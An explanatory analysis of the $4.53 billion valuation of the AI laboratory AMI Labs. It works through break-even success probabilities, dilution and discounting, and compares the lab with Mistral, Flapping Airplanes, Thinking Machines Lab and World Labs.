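Investors pay for European alternatives to American AI. In September, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest round ever for a European technology company, while promoting AI independence as a "new technological frontier" (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine*). But Mistral has models that a government or bank can use today, while AMI Labs can't make anyone less dependent on American software until it has software of its own to offer.

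Patience pointed out that a laboratory training its models on Nvidia chips isn't independent of American technology. He preferred the term "strategic autonomy", meaning that a buyer doesn't rely completely on any one foreign supplier, and thought AMI Labs had a better claim to this than most. The Next Web reported that LeCun presented AMI Labs at the RAISE Summit as a global company rather than a national champion. That description better fits its four offices and international investors. European independence probably helped AMI Labs attract investors such as Bpifrance, but it's a weak reason to value the company in the billions.

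### What the price requires

A simple calculation shows what someone paying this price had to believe. Suppose AMI Labs either succeeds or ends up worth nothing. The investors break even on average if:

chance of success × value if it succeeds = $4.53 billion

To justify its valuation with a 5% chance of success, the company has to be worth $4.53 billion ÷ 0.05, or $90.6 billion, if it succeeds. That is nearly four times Mistral's valuation in September.

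The $90.6 billion figure leaves out later rounds, in which AMI Labs would issue new shares and so reduce the earlier investors' percentage. If those rounds dilute them by 25%, a fund that bought 1% ends up with 0.75%, and the company has to be worth about $121 billion ($90.6 billion ÷ 0.75). A 25% dilution is not a pessimistic assumption, since the first round alone sold 22.7% of the company.

The calculation also leaves out how long investors have to wait for their money. The last column below assumes that they wait eight years and want an average return of 10% a year. Venture funds often aim for much more from a single company to allow for the ones that fail, but the first column here already accounts for failure.

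| Chance of success | Value needed | With 25% dilution | With dilution and 10% a year for eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $453 billion | $604 billion | $1,295 billion |
| 5% | $91 billion | $121 billion | $259 billion |
| 10% | $45 billion | $60 billion | $129 billion |
| 20% | $23 billion | $30 billion | $65 billion |

If the stock market valued AMI Labs at ten times its annual sales, a $121 billion valuation would require sales of about $12 billion a year, or 600 customers paying $20 million each. The world has at least 600 large manufacturers, but each customer would have to save well over $20 million a year to make the purchase worthwhile.

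The value AMI Labs needs to reach is lower if it also has a chance of moderate success. AMD paid $8.2 billion for World Labs. A 20% chance of a sale at that price would add $1.64 billion to AMI Labs' average value. The 5% outcome would then have to contribute only the remaining $2.89 billion, so in that outcome the company would need to be worth $57.8 billion before dilution, down from $90.6 billion.

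None of this proves that the price was right or wrong. It depends on the chance of success and what the company would be worth if it succeeded, and people who disagree about both can accept the same price. In the extreme case Leibovici hopes for, where success means a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.6% chance is enough to break even after dilution. If the real chance is 0.1%, the price was six times too high, but no one can tell those two chances apart by looking at a laboratory with a dozen people.

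Whether AMI Labs succeeds or fails won't settle whether its valuation was reasonable. An investor who correctly put its chance of success at 5% would still expect the company to fail. Only a long record of similar investments could show whether investors who pay such prices tend to be right.

The price may have been too high. Investors who thought AMI Labs had a 1% chance of success didn't buy, and they had no easy way to bet against a private company, so the optimists set the price. Some buyers also wanted more than a financial return. Unlike a venture fund, Toyota or Samsung might accept a poor investment in exchange for early use of the technology.

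### What other laboratories cost

AMI Labs' valuation looks ordinary beside those of other laboratories that raised large sums before they had a product. The closest match is Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. Like AMI Labs, it started in late 2025 and rejects the usual approach to building AI. It wants to train AI with much less data and computing.

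| Laboratory | Date | Raised | Valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | 2024 | $230 million | $1 billion | No product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | A year before its first model |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $4.53 billion, post-money | About a dozen staff; no product or revenue |
| Flapping Airplanes | October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion | A couple of dozen staff; no product or customers |

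The World Labs figures come from Patience, and the Flapping Airplanes staff count comes from *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). Only AMI Labs' valuation is definitely post-money. Flapping Airplanes was valued 32% higher than AMI Labs if its $6 billion valuation includes the new money, and 55% higher if it doesn't.

If AMI Labs was absurdly expensive, so were most of its peers. Flapping Airplanes still had nothing to sell, although its valuation had quadrupled since January. Emulate was negotiating at about the same valuation as AMI Labs in September, when it was only a month old and had no Turing Award winner.

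AMI Labs' valuation may well be too high even if it is in line with those of similar companies, because they could all be overpriced. The comparison shows only that AMI Labs' investors didn't pay much more than the going rate.

An optimist would be most tempted to compare AMI Labs with Thinking Machines Lab, whose valuation has more than tripled since its first round. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and admitted that it was not the best available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). It also sells Tinker, a service that lets companies adapt language models to their own work (董, *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*). By September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion.

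Nvidia would supply about half of that money, according to a briefing that Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor, gave its own backers (Dina, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab was still preparing the round as of early November. In March, Nvidia had made a "significant investment" in the company, which agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computers (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). A supplier with that much to sell may pay more for shares than an ordinary investor would, so $40 billion is a poor guide to what the company is worth.

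World Labs is a better benchmark because AMD bought the whole company. The sale price was 81% above AMI Labs' valuation after the March round. But World Labs had been working for more than two years and had two models to show, and AMD wanted its help designing chips as well as its business. AMD also paid in its own shares, so the sellers' final return depends on how those shares perform.

### No new price since March

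AMI Labs does not appear to have raised more money or been revalued between March and early December 2026. Sacra lists the seed round as the company's only disclosed funding. The $4.53 billion valuation is therefore nine months old, and investors set it before most of the year's JEPA experiments and before LLMs proved several famous conjectures.

Patience predicts that the terms of the next round will be the first real market test of the company's research. If AMI Labs raised money in March 2028, a pre-money valuation of about $5.5 billion would give the first investors a paper gain of 10% a year. A valuation below $4.53 billion would give them a paper loss.
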